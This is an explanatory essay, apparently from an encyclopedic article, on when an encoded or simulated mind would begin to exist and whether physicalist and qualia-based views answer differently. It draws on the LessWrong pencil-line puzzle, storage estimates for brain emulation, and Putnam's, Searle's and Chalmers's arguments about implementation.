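# When a simulated or encoded mind comes into existence, and whether physicalist and qualia-based accounts differ on the answer

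## The pencil-line puzzle and the terms it needs

An encoded mind is a mind whose details exist as data, in a computer file or in some other physical form. A simulated mind is one that a computer works through step by step. Philosophers disagree about whether either could be conscious. If one could, it looks harder to say when it begins to exist than to say when a human being does. People disagree about when an embryo becomes somebody, but they are all considering one continuous process in one body. A mind that passes from paper to computer to chip to living tissue could have begun at any of several very different stages, and which one looks right may depend on whether consciousness is physical or something more.

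*The "Scary problem of Qualia"*, an anonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong (19 December 2012), gives a compact version of the puzzle. Its author assumes that consciousness reduces to physics, with no separate mental ingredient, and infers that any physical arrangement with the same logical structure as consciousness would also be conscious. The author then imagines a pencil line that encodes what happens in a sentient being's mind over a period of time. The line is long and complicated, and the sheet of paper is very large, so that it can hold enough detail. If the inference is right, the line should itself be a sentient being, even though it is only a line on paper.

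The story goes on. A device decodes the line and stimulates a reader's brain, so that the reader partly thinks the recorded thoughts. A powerful computer simulates the person. The data then go onto a chip and into an android, which walks off to live a life. Finally an engineer builds a biological brain whose chemistry has the same structure as the data on the chip. Did the person come into existence

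1. when the pencil line came into existence,
2. when whoever drew the line thought of how to draw it,
3. when the device decoded the line,
4. when the computer simulated the person from the line,
5. when somebody recorded the person onto the chip for the android, or
6. when somebody translated the contents of the chip into a biological brain that produces the same thoughts?

The numbers do not follow the order of events, since moment 2 comes before moment 1. Moment 5, which is easy to misread, is the storing of data on a chip. The android's first waking second is in the story but not on the list. The post also does not explain where the encoded life came from. Whoever drew the line might have copied the life from a person who had already lived it, or might have worked out every thought from scratch. The two would involve very different thinking at moment 2.

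### Records, runs and replays

Much of the puzzle depends on the difference between a mind's activity and a description of that activity. If someone films a row of dominoes falling, the fall is the activity and the video is a description of it.

At any instant some tiles are upright and others lie flat. That pattern is the *state* of the row, and the ordered series of patterns, from the first push to the last tile, is its *trajectory*. For a mind, the state is everything a description keeps about it at one instant. The pencil line has to capture a trajectory. *The "Scary problem of Qualia"* is by a writer who remarked, in a comment the writer later withdrew, that a still image of a mind's structure would not be a recording of a thought, because a thought takes time.

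While the real tiles fall, each state causes the next, which makes the process a *run*. In a run of a mind, each state arises from the one before by the mind's own rules, whatever those turn out to be. The video file on the phone is a *record*, a static object that stores a description. Playing the video is a *replay*, which shows the same states in the same order but takes each one from the file. On the screen, the fall of the fifth tile does not cause the sixth to fall. The phone also needs a *decoder*, in this case the software that turns a long string of numbers into pictures of dominoes. A decoder for the pencil line would be the rule or device that turns the line into a description of a mind.

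The run and the replay might look exactly alike from across the room. But if someone removed the sixth tile before the push, the real row would stop at the fifth, whereas covering the sixth tile on the screen would not stop the seventh from falling in the video. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what a system would have done if its state or input had been different. The row and the video share a trajectory but differ in their counterfactuals, and philosophers dispute whether this kind of difference could matter to whether anyone is conscious.

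In these terms, the pencil line at moment 1 and the chip at moment 5 are both records. Moment 4 is ambiguous. The computer carries out a run if it takes only the first state from the line and calculates the rest, but it produces a replay if it reads every state off the line in turn. For a replay, "simulated the person" overstates what the computer does.

A *computation* is an abstract pattern of steps, which someone could write out on paper without any machine to follow it. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical process and a computation that the process really carries out, and what "really" requires here is a hard question. A slow computer might need an hour to simulate one second of a person's life. The hour is *host time* and the second is *simulated time*, so "when did it begin?" can have two correct answers, one in host time and one in simulated time.

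### What "qualia" means

In the post, "qualia" means an "ontologically distinct basic mental element", a nonphysical ingredient of the world that produces consciousness. Under this definition, physicalists must reject qualia, and the choice seems to be between physics and qualia.

Most philosophers use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Qualia* distinguishes four uses. The broadest covers whatever a person can notice, on introspection, about what an experience is like. Staring at a bright turquoise patch feels different from staring at a dull brown one, so the two experiences differ in their qualia. In 1929, C. I. Lewis used the word more narrowly, for properties of sense-data, the inner nonphysical pictures that some philosophers thought we are aware of in perception. A third use, perhaps the most common in recent years, covers features of an experience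 that fix how it feels and do not consist in its representing anything, whether or not they are physical. Daniel Dennett's use is the most restrictive. He defines qualia as nonphysical properties that nobody can put into words or be mistaken about in their own case.

The post's usage is close to Dennett's, except that it oddly treats qualia as the source of experience, while Dennett treats them as properties of experience. A person can deny that qualia of either sort exist and still agree that turquoise looks different from brown. In a broader sense, "qualia" covers such differences in how things look. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Qualia* also reports this broad sense as current. It says the word lost its tie to sense-data in the second half of the twentieth century and became a synonym for the "what-it-is-likeness" of experience. So the word "qualia" alone leaves open whether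 the felt qualities are physical, and a physicalist can believe in them.

A closely related term is *phenomenal consciousness*, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Having a toothache is such a state, though the tooth itself presumably has no experience.

### Three ways to begin

Philosophers have long asked when human beings begin, and their work shows that the question about the pencil line runs several questions together:

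- When does the first experience occur?
- When is there a subject, meaning someone or something able to have experiences?
- When does this particular person begin?

One commenter on the post, DaFranker, took the puzzle to be about when the entity is first aware of anything at all. Another replied that this happens at a certain stage of development, as it does in human babies. The second commenter also suspected that the phrase "come into existence" depends on an assumption beyond physics, and thought the choice between physicalism and qualia made no difference to the puzzle.

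A subject able to have experiences may exist before its first experience. Suppose the computer at moment 4 starts the simulated person in deep, dreamless sleep and wakes her after an hour of simulated time. Her first experience comes when she wakes. But nearly everyone thinks a sleeping human being is still a subject, and if that is right, it is hard to see why she would not have been one from the start. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, draw a related distinction between creature consciousness, which belongs to a whole person or animal, and state consciousness, which belongs to a single mental state. Being a subject in the sense needed here requires slightly less than creature consciousness as people usually understand it, because a dreamless sleeper is not aware of anything but still has the capacity to be.

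When a particular person begins is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Identity* opens with questions including "When did I begin?", and distinguishes what makes something a person from what it takes for a given person to go on existing. John Locke counted as a person any thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as the same being at different times. An embryo does not meet that standard, but it does not follow that you were never an embryo. If you are a biological organism, you existed before you could think and became a person later, much as someone becomes a student. The conclusion that you came into being when the embryo developed the required mental capacities needs a further assumption, that anything that is a person could never exist without being one.

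So if the organism view is right, a particular person might begin before there is any subject. With an encoded mind, the gap can be much wider. If the line describes the life of a woman who lived a century ago, and the simulation of her is that same woman, then she began long before anybody picked up the pencil. If the simulation is someone new who resembles her, the person at moment 4 may have no earlier history. The simulation might have its first experience at the same instant in both cases, so answering one of the three questions does not answer the other two.

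### Physicalism, its rivals and the rules that link mind to matter

*Physicalism* is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains the idea with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry or clutter. Likewise, if physicalism is true, any world that matched ours in every physical detail would also contain the same experiences.

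A *qualia-based account* is any view on which the physical facts do not by themselves guarantee experience. The standard example is the philosophical zombie, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that has no experience. Physicalists can admit that the description of a zombie contains no obvious contradiction, but they have to deny that a zombie could exist.

Qualia-based accounts come in several kinds. Property dualists hold that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and irreducible to them, though the same thing can have both. The Encyclopedia of Neuroscience's *Dualism (Property Dualism, Substance dualism)* gives the human brain as an example. Substance dualists, most famously René Descartes, hold that mental properties belong to a mind or soul that is distinct from the body and from every part of it. Panpsychists hold that mentality is a fundamental feature of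 nature and is present throughout it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Panpsychism* explains, a panpsychist can hold that a rock's fundamental parts have some very basic kind of experience while the rock itself has none. A panpsychist can hold the same view of a pencil line and its graphite.

None of these positions alone picks out one of the six moments. Physicalism implies that some set of physical facts settles when experience begins, but it doesn't identify the set. A dualist who believes that minds depend on brains in a regular way still has to describe that regularity. Both need a *bridging principle*, a rule that matches physical conditions to experiences. A physicalist will usually read the rule as an identity, so that the experience just is the physical condition, while a dualist will read it as a law of nature connecting two different things.

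Functionalism is the best-known source of such rules. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whatever material fills that role. On a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of flesh or silicon. On the computational version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces chiefly to Hilary Putnam, the role is a place in a table of instructions. Each line of the table has the form "if the machine is in state *S<sub>i</sub>* and receives input *I<sub>j</sub>*, it goes into state *S<sub>k</sub>* and produces output *O<sub>l</sub>*". The table covers inputs that never arrive, so it contains counterfactuals as well as the machine's actual history. Functionalism is neutral between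 physicalism and dualism, since its definition allows a non-physical state to fill the role, but most functionalists have been physicalists.

In the first step of the puzzle, the post goes from "consciousness is physical" to "a matching logical structure is enough for consciousness", which is a much stronger claim. Another commenter, RolfAndreassen, objected that whatever it is about carbon atoms arranged as a brain that causes consciousness, or is consciousness, a line on paper has nothing like it. A physicalist can consistently make this objection. Even functionalism does not obviously imply that the line is conscious. It defines mental states by their causal roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause, and the marks on the paper do not cause one another.

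*Integrated information theory*, or IIT, has a different rule, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-effect structure and not to the program it runs. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from features that they take every experience to have, such as being a unified whole, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. They conclude that an experience is identical to a certain cause-effect structure within the system, with no further ingredient. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, stress that the theory is non-computational and in principle applies to any patch of matter. Roughly, a patch is conscious if it is more integrated, by the theory's measure, than every other patch that overlaps with it.

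IIT does not fit neatly under either heading. Albantakis and her co-authors list physicalism among their assumptions, but by "physical" they mean only what an observer can detect and manipulate, and they treat experience as the one thing whose existence is beyond doubt. Barrett and colleagues find a distinct flavour of panpsychism in the theory, but *Consciousness* (2014), an earlier presentation of it, says that heaps of sand and networks in which signals travel only forward are not conscious.

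In the pencil-line story, IIT differs from functionalism in practice at moment 4. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer that simulated a person's neural activity in extraordinary detail would be unconscious under IIT, whatever software it ran, because the whole machine would probably divide into many parts, each with little causal structure. A silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

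## What a record of a mind contains and what its decoder adds

The first three moments on the list are the drawing of the pencil line, the thinking behind it and its decoding. Whether anyone could exist that early depends partly on what the line contains, which the phrase "encodes a mind" doesn't specify. The line might contain one instant of a life, every instant in order, or only the first instant and the rule that produces the rest.

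### One instant, a whole life, or a start and a rule

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, an essay inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, places a mind and its surroundings inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule updates every cell at each tick. Nothing enters or leaves the grid. The state at any tick is a three-dimensional array of numbers. Saving the state at every tick produces a four-dimensional array, called the trajectory.

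Saving every array is wasteful, because the grid is closed and its rule is deterministic. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the first state and *F* is the rule, then *s*<sub>1</sub> = *F*(*s*<sub>0</sub>), *s*<sub>2</sub> = *F*(*s*<sub>1</sub>), and so on. For example, a toy system might have the numbers 1 to 10 as its states and a rule that doubles the number, then subtracts 11 if the result is more than 10. Starting from 1, it goes through 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. A note reading "start at 1 and apply the rule nine times" carries the same information about this history as the full list.

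The note does contain more than the list, because its rule determines what would have followed 7, a number that a list stopping after 1, 2, 4, 8, 5 never reaches. But both describe exactly the same actual events. For a mind that is not closed, the note would also have to include everything that reached the mind from outside and, if chance plays a part in how brains work, the outcome of each chance event.

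So information alone cannot determine when the person begins. Someone who thinks a mind exists once its whole life is on paper should also think it exists when the paper holds only the first instant and the rule, although nobody could point to the person's tenth birthday on that paper. Decoding the line, calculating from it and copying the data onto a chip add no information about that life, so if the person begins at moment 4 and not at moment 1, something else has to make the difference.

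*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* also considers the opposite view. If a full trajectory is already on a hard disk, it seems not to matter whether a computer loads it into working memory, since both only store data. The author finds this view tempting, and can just about imagine a person living on the disk, with the length of the file serving as that person's time. The paper then imagines each frame on its own disk, with the disks moved to different countries and finally to different galaxies. The frames were separate from the start, so distance shouldn't matter, yet the author finds it hard to believe that anyone is conscious across disks so far apart. Only a rule for ordering the frames still joins them, and that rule belongs to the decoder.

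### How much paper a mind would need

A record of what someone did or wrote would not be enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

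A rough estimate of what would be enough can start from synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites a standard textbook figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in an adult human brain, though other counts are much higher. Each synapse has a strength, and Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how finely the brain sets it. In tissue from the rat hippocampus, they compared pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have the same history, so any difference in their size shows how imprecise the process is. The paired synapses were nearly identical in size, while sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. This allows about 26 distinguishable strengths,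 or 4.7 bits per synapse (2<sup>4.7</sup> is about 26).

Multiplying the two figures gives 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. Now divide a sheet of A4 into squares 0.1 mm across and let a pencil mark in a square stand for 1 and a blank for 0. The sheet has 2,100 × 2,970 squares, so it holds about 6.2 million bits, and one set of synaptic strengths fills some 75 million sheets. As a single piece of paper, that would cover 4.7 square kilometres. (An unbroken line would need more, because its marks have to join up.)

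The figure depends on a few synapse pairs from rats, but it has held up reasonably well. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same tissue by a different method and found 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse, which would reduce the total by at most ten million sheets.

A much bigger problem is that a list of strengths leaves out which neurons the synapses connect. Nowinski allows 14 bytes per synapse to identify the two neurons and the two terminals that meet there, about 24 times as much as the strength takes up. Even strengths and wiring together do not make a complete state, because they omit what the neurons are doing at that instant. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the storage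 for one brain at several levels of detail and collected earlier estimates of related quantities. Converted to sheets of A4, some of these figures look like this:

| What the record holds | Bits | Sheets of A4 |
|---|---|---|
| What a person has learned, on a psychological estimate by Thomas Landauer | 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 240 |
| Synaptic strengths alone | 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 75 million |
| Strengths and wiring | 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.9 billion |
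| A network of simplified neurons that fire in pulses | 6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10 billion |
| Every nerve impulse in a lifetime, on John von Neumann's estimate | 10<sup>20</sup> | 16 trillion |
| Every molecule in the brain at one instant | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The record of a lifetime of impulses is closer to a trajectory than to a state, and on paper it would cover an area about the size of Egypt. The molecular record would cover the Earth nearly 50,000 times. Nobody knows which row is the right one. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs central and unresolved.

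### The objection that such records are too big

In the discussion under *The "Scary problem of Qualia"*, the commenter alanog recalled a dialogue by Douglas Hofstadter about a huge book of numbers transcribed from Einstein's brain. A reader could use the book to work out how Einstein would have answered any question, and so hold a conversation with it. Ilya Shpitser replied that such a book is "not physical", since Einstein's computations are far too big to fit in a book. He argued that a reductionist should stick to physics, and that doing so gets rid of many counterintuitive thought experiments.

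He is right about some of them. One way to make the book would be to list a reply to every conversation that anyone could have with Einstein. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, repeat the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that such a table could be finite. People usually decide that someone is conscious after a fairly short exchange, so the table can limit the length of its conversations. But it would still be too large to fit in the observable universe.

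The other way to make the book is to write down the state of Einstein's brain and the rules by which it changes, and leave the calculations to the reader. This fits alanog's description just as well, and the book wouldn't be too large to store. The synaptic strengths come to about 59 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard disks, and even the ten-billion-sheet version would fit in a data centre. So Shpitser's objection rules out the table of all possible replies, and probably the pencil line with every molecule on it, but not a stored state, or a start state with a rule. Those are enough to raise the question about moment 1.

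### How a decoder can supply the content

So far the line has used a plain code, in which a mark means 1 and a blank means 0. With other codes it becomes less clear that the description is in the line at all. Consider the eight-bit record 10110010 and a decoder that combines it with a key by *exclusive-or*, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

| | |
|---|---|
| Record | 10110010 |
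| Key | 11011110 |
| Result | 01101100 |

In the standard computer code for text, 01101100 is the letter "l". With the key 11010011, the same record gives 01100001, the letter "a". Each of the 256 possible keys gives a different one of the 256 possible results, so somebody can get any letter out of this record by choosing the key. But they must already know which letter they want before they can find the right key. Swapping the record and the key also leaves the result unchanged, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which is the message and which is the means of reading it.

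The same trick works at any length. For any 75 million sheets of random marks and any possible set of synaptic strengths, there is a key that turns the marks into that set. A commenter called CronoDAS made a similar point in the 2012 discussion, saying that for any string of bits, he could design a computer that would treat it as "Program Dave", a program for a conscious mind.

*The Cacophony Hypothesis*, an essay whose comments continue this debate, takes the idea to its extreme. It supposes that running the right program produces a conscious person called Alice. The computer reads its ones and zeros by a fixed set of rules. Another set of rules, which first turns every 11 into 1 and every 00 into 0 and then applies the original rules, should work equally well on a suitably altered input. The essay finds no point at which more complicated rules would stop working. Eventually the rules can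 contain everything and the input nothing, as in the rule "1 simulates the entirety of Alice". But if that is allowed, any object simulates anybody under some rule. On this view, all possible simulations are already going on, starting one only lets us observe it, and none of the six moments is when a mind begins to exist.

The essay's conclusion is conditional. It leaves open that no simulation is ever conscious, in which case the cacophony never starts. The argument is weak where it treats a rule as available just because it is mathematically possible. A rule that turns "1" into Alice has to contain a full description of her. There is no decoder until someone writes that description down, and the written description is then another enormous record that raises the same question as the pencil line. One commenter said that such a decoder throws away the "1" and replays a separate recording,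 which seems right. Philosophers have used the same freedom of interpretation to argue that a rock runs every program, but that argument concerns physical processes, not static marks like the pencil line.

### Charging the decoder

The natural remedy is to count what the decoder contributes, for example by measuring its length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a description *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. *K*(*x* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* given the record *r* as input. The difference, *K*(*x*) − *K*(*x* | *r*), measures how much of the description the record supplies.

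Suppose that Alice's synaptic strengths cannot be compressed, so that *K*(*x*) is 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, and that a program for reading the plain code takes ten million bits. The plain pencil line then supplies all but a fifty-millionth of the description. The record "1" supplies practically none of it, and the same is true of the sheet of random marks without the key.

The second way is to count the computing work that decoding requires. The main source is Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Aaronson was answering an argument about waterfalls that Hilary Putnam and John Searle made in different versions. A waterfall takes each of its possible initial states to some final state. Someone who chooses suitable labels for those states can describe the waterfall as computing any one-to-one matching of inputs to outputs, including one that gives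 good chess moves. Searle concluded that computation of this kind has no psychological relevance.

Aaronson asked how anyone would use a waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need a fast method for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another for reading a good move from the final state. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that any such method would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectured that any chess program that consults a waterfall can be matched by one that doesn't, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, regardless of who is looking at it. He hasn't proved this, but the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who thinks the water would help.

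Aaronson drew a general test from the way complexity theorists compare problems. To show that problem A is at least as hard as problem B, they translate B into A. If the translator is powerful enough to solve B itself, the comparison is worthless, because the translator doesn't need a solution to A. So they restrict the translator, often to a machine with very little working memory. Similarly, he held that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if someone can show the equivalence with methods too weak to perform either computation.

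Measuring the decoder's contribution by its length can give the opposite answer from measuring it by the work it does, even for the same line. Suppose the line holds only a start state and a rule. A program that applies a written rule to a written state can be short, so by length the line contributes nearly everything. But if the decoder has to produce the rest of the life, it must calculate every later state, which is nearly all the work. It is then carrying out a run, so the decoding at moment 3 has become the simulation at moment 4. If the paper holds the full trajectory, the decoder only has to read it, because somebody else did the work earlier.

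### A threshold or only a scale

A decoder could hold one per cent of Alice's description, half of it, or all but one bit. Either measure would give a number in each case, but neither determines the number at which the line stops containing her.

The numbers also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command "Alice", her description is one word long. A commenter on *The Cacophony Hypothesis* pointed out that moving from one language to another adds only a fixed length, that of a program that translates between them. This length eventually stops mattering if descriptions grow without limit, but Alice's description has a finite size, and the translator could account for all of it. Aaronson acknowledges the same weakness in complexity theory generally. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10<sup>60</sup> steps, which is infeasible in practice but counts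 only as a constant in a theory about ever larger boards. He replies that constants are rarely so extreme in practice. His test for equivalence gives a yes or no answer only after someone has decided how weak the translator must be.

A scale can still settle the extreme cases, which are very far apart. Only a language designed with Alice already in it would let "1" stand for her, so the cacophony gives no good reason to think that she is everywhere. Another commenter on the essay accepted a gradient and suggested that our concern for encoded minds should fade as the encodings get stranger. The middle cases are harder. A third commenter imagined one program that turns random noise into a conscious agent, where the noise seems to contribute little, and another that decrypts a mind from data that look just like noise. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether the program or the data mattered.

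The device at moment 3 belongs in this middle region. When it stimulates the reader's brain, somebody certainly has an experience, but the reader was already conscious. The reader's brain is also part of the decoder, and it has its own 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and a lifetime of memories. When the recorded woman thinks of her mother's kitchen, the reader may fill in the smell of a different kitchen. Readers of a novel fill in details in much the same way, and nobody supposes that its heroine begins to exist when someone opens the book.

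### Where the trajectory came from

Even a perfect record in a plain code leaves out its own history, which affects the answer to when the mind comes into existence. In a comment later withdrawn, the original poster wrote that nothing links the recorded experience to a particular time, unless some agent simulated it in order to record it. A commenter called quiet thought of consciousness as a process and found no motion in the line. Quiet traced the line's causes back to a pencil, a hand and a mind controlling the hand.

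The simplest source of the record would be a living brain. If someone scanned a woman's brain throughout her life and drew the result as a line, the recorded experiences happened during her life, before anyone drew the line.

The drawer might instead have computed the trajectory, which would be a run. If a run is enough for experience, as many functionalists would say, the first experience came at moment 2, before the pencil touched the paper, and the drawing is only a record of the results. No human could compute the trajectory unaided. At one bit per second, writing out the strengths for a single instant would take about 15 million years. The drawer would therefore have to be something like a very large computer, and according to integrated information theory, an ordinary computer would have no experience while computing the trajectory. If the drawer had copied the line from another sheet,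 they would have computed nothing, and the first experience could not have come at moment 2.

The last possible source is chance. Random marks would match a given set of synaptic strengths with a probability of one in 2<sup>4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup></sup>, a number with about 140 trillion digits, and a match to a whole trajectory is even less likely. But it is possible, and it is the only one of the three cases in which no brain or computation came first. By description length, the chance line is as good a record as the other two, because the same short decoder turns it into the same description. Anyone who holds that a record is enough for a mind has to accept that one began here, in an accidental pattern that nobody had read, which most people will find very hard to believe. If they are still inclined to choose moment 1 when the line comes from a brain or a computer, it is probably because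 somebody may already have had the experiences in those cases.

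## When a physical process counts as running a mind

In the discussion under *The "Scary problem of Qualia"*, a commenter called Karl answered the six-part question by saying that the person came into existence "whenever a computation isomorphic to verself was performed", where "isomorphic" means having the same structure. DaFranker replied that this seemed trivially true, and that everything then depended on what "performed" means. That reply is fair, because two people could accept Karl's answer and still disagree about whether a sheet of paper, a decoder or a chip performs the computation.

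RolfAndreassen's comments in the same thread show why the word needs a definition. He wrote that the atoms in his desk correspond to the atoms in his head if we may freely choose which atom stands for which, so the desk can represent his brain, "but only in my head!" Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already developed much the same idea into a serious problem for the view that minds are computations.

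### Putnam's rock

By 1988 Putnam had turned against computational functionalism, the view he had done most to establish. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. The doubling system in the previous section is one with ten states.

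In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) spells out the definition of implementation Putnam seems to have had in mind. A physical system implements an automaton if we can label its physical states with the automaton's states so that each physical state causes the next and the labels follow the automaton's rule.

One example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:04 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because light and gravity from its changing surroundings constantly affect it. Here *s*<sub>1</sub> covers all the states the rock goes through in the first minute, *s*<sub>2</sub> all those in the second, and so on.

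| Minute starting at | State of the rock | Label for the A–B automaton | Label for the doubling automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*<sub>1</sub> | A | 1 |
| 12:01 | *s*<sub>2</sub> | B | 2 |
| 12:02 | *s*<sub>3</sub> | A | 4 |
| 12:03 | *s*<sub>4</sub> | B | 8 |

The label A now means "*s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub>", and B means "*s*<sub>2</sub> or *s*<sub>4</sub>". The rock goes through A, B, A, B, so it runs the program. The last column shows that it also runs the doubling program during the same four minutes. If a finite automaton could describe Alice's whole mind, we could label the rock's states with that automaton's states, and the rock would run it. If running the right automaton is enough for having a mind, the rock would then have her mind and everyone else's.

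Putnam concluded in *Representation and Reality* that computational functionalism can't be the foundation of a theory of mind. The book is still the starting point for arguments against machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) builds on it to argue that a theory fails to explain consciousness if it can't distinguish conscious systems from rocks.

The rock is a better candidate than the pencil line because it changes, and its earlier states help cause its later ones. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "*s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub>" is an artificial state. He thinks it should be an objective matter whether something has a mind, and he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule this one out.

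### Searle's wall

In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as Wordstar, an early word processor, so the wall is running Wordstar. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result, for example by requiring the right causal relations between the program's states. But he had another argument that he considered deeper. Computation consists of operations on symbols, such as zeros and ones, and nothing is a zero or a one just because of its physics. An object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Searle held that a pattern of physical events is likewise a computation only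 for someone who interprets it as one.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how what a device computes depends on the interpreter. The device has two inputs and one output, and outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, but "or" if we swap the meanings.

However, the output voltage for each pair of inputs doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A functionalist can say that experience depends on this pattern of causes and effects, and that swapping 1 and 0 throughout a simulated brain changes only our description of it. If Searle is right that the pattern is not a "computation" until somebody interprets it, the functionalist can stop calling it one and still hold that experience depends on it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends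 a position of this kind, and accepts that some readers may not want to call it computational.

This reply helps the functionalist only if patterns of the relevant kind are rare, and it fails if the rock has them all.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a physical system must satisfy certain counterfactuals to implement an automaton. The rock runs the A–B automaton only if it would go into a B state whenever it was in an A state, however it had got into the A state. The rock fails to meet this requirement in two ways.

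One problem is that the rock's transitions are unreliable. It went from *s*<sub>2</sub> to *s*<sub>3</sub> only because of the particular sun and wind at the time. If a cloud had passed over at 12:02, the rock might have gone into an unlabeled state. Putnam argued that a being with perfect mathematical ability could deduce the rock's next state from its present one, but he assumed that this being also knew what the surroundings would do during the next minute. Chalmers objects that the present state has to bring about the next one without relying on what the surroundings happen to do.

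The other problem is that Putnam's mapping leaves out states the automaton doesn't enter during the run. In four minutes, the doubling automaton goes through 1, 2, 4 and 8, but its rule also requires 7 to lead to 3. No state of the rock is labelled 7, and if we gave one that label, we would have no reason to expect it to lead to a state labelled 3. Putnam has matched only a *trace* of the automaton, the states it goes through on one occasion.

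### A clock, a dial and a memory

Chalmers then shows that adding a clock and a dial to an object overcomes both problems. The clock is a part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone sets. A mark on a rock could serve as a dial.

Suppose an automaton has states A and B, which lead to each other, and states C and D, which also lead to each other. We label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. The dial is actually at 1, so C never comes up. But if the object were in a C state, it would still go into a D state, because the clock would tick and the dial would stay where it was. As long as the clock never runs out of new states, the same labeling method works for every automaton that takes no input.

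So counterfactuals alone don't rule out trivial cases. Chalmers attributes this to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton can have only one successor, so the automaton consists of a few unbranching sequences, each ending in a loop. A person would have reacted differently if the world had gone differently, so a human life doesn't have this structure.

The clock no longer implements the automaton when the next state depends on the input as well as the present state, because the clock ticks on in the same way whatever the input is. For automata with inputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements them. If he was right, having a mind is just behaving in the right way, and functionalism becomes behaviourism, which it was supposed to improve on.

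Chalmers finds that this is nearly true. Suppose one machine outputs zero whenever it receives a number, while another first works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we give the simple machine a dial and a memory that stores every input, each possible history of inputs leaves the memory in a different state. We can label that state with whatever state the prime-testing machine would have reached after the same inputs. All the counterfactuals then hold, so the simple machine implements the prime-tester, even though it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but he sees no easy way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

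### States with separate parts

Chalmers objects that these automata treat a whole state as one item with no internal structure. But Alice's state at an instant is the condition of billions of neurons, each of which affects others. He therefore introduces *combinatorial-state automata*, in which a state is a list of values and the rule determines the next value of each item from the present values and the input. To implement one, an object must have a separate physical region for each item, and the regions must affect one another as the rule requires.

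Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a very small system that shows what this adds. It has two parts, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step,

new *x* = old *y*, and new *y* = old *x* ⊕ *u*,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, the operation from the previous section that gives 1 when two bits differ. If *x* starts at 1, *y* starts at 0 and the input stays at 0, the pair goes (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1). This is the sequence A, B, A, B again, except that each state now has parts.

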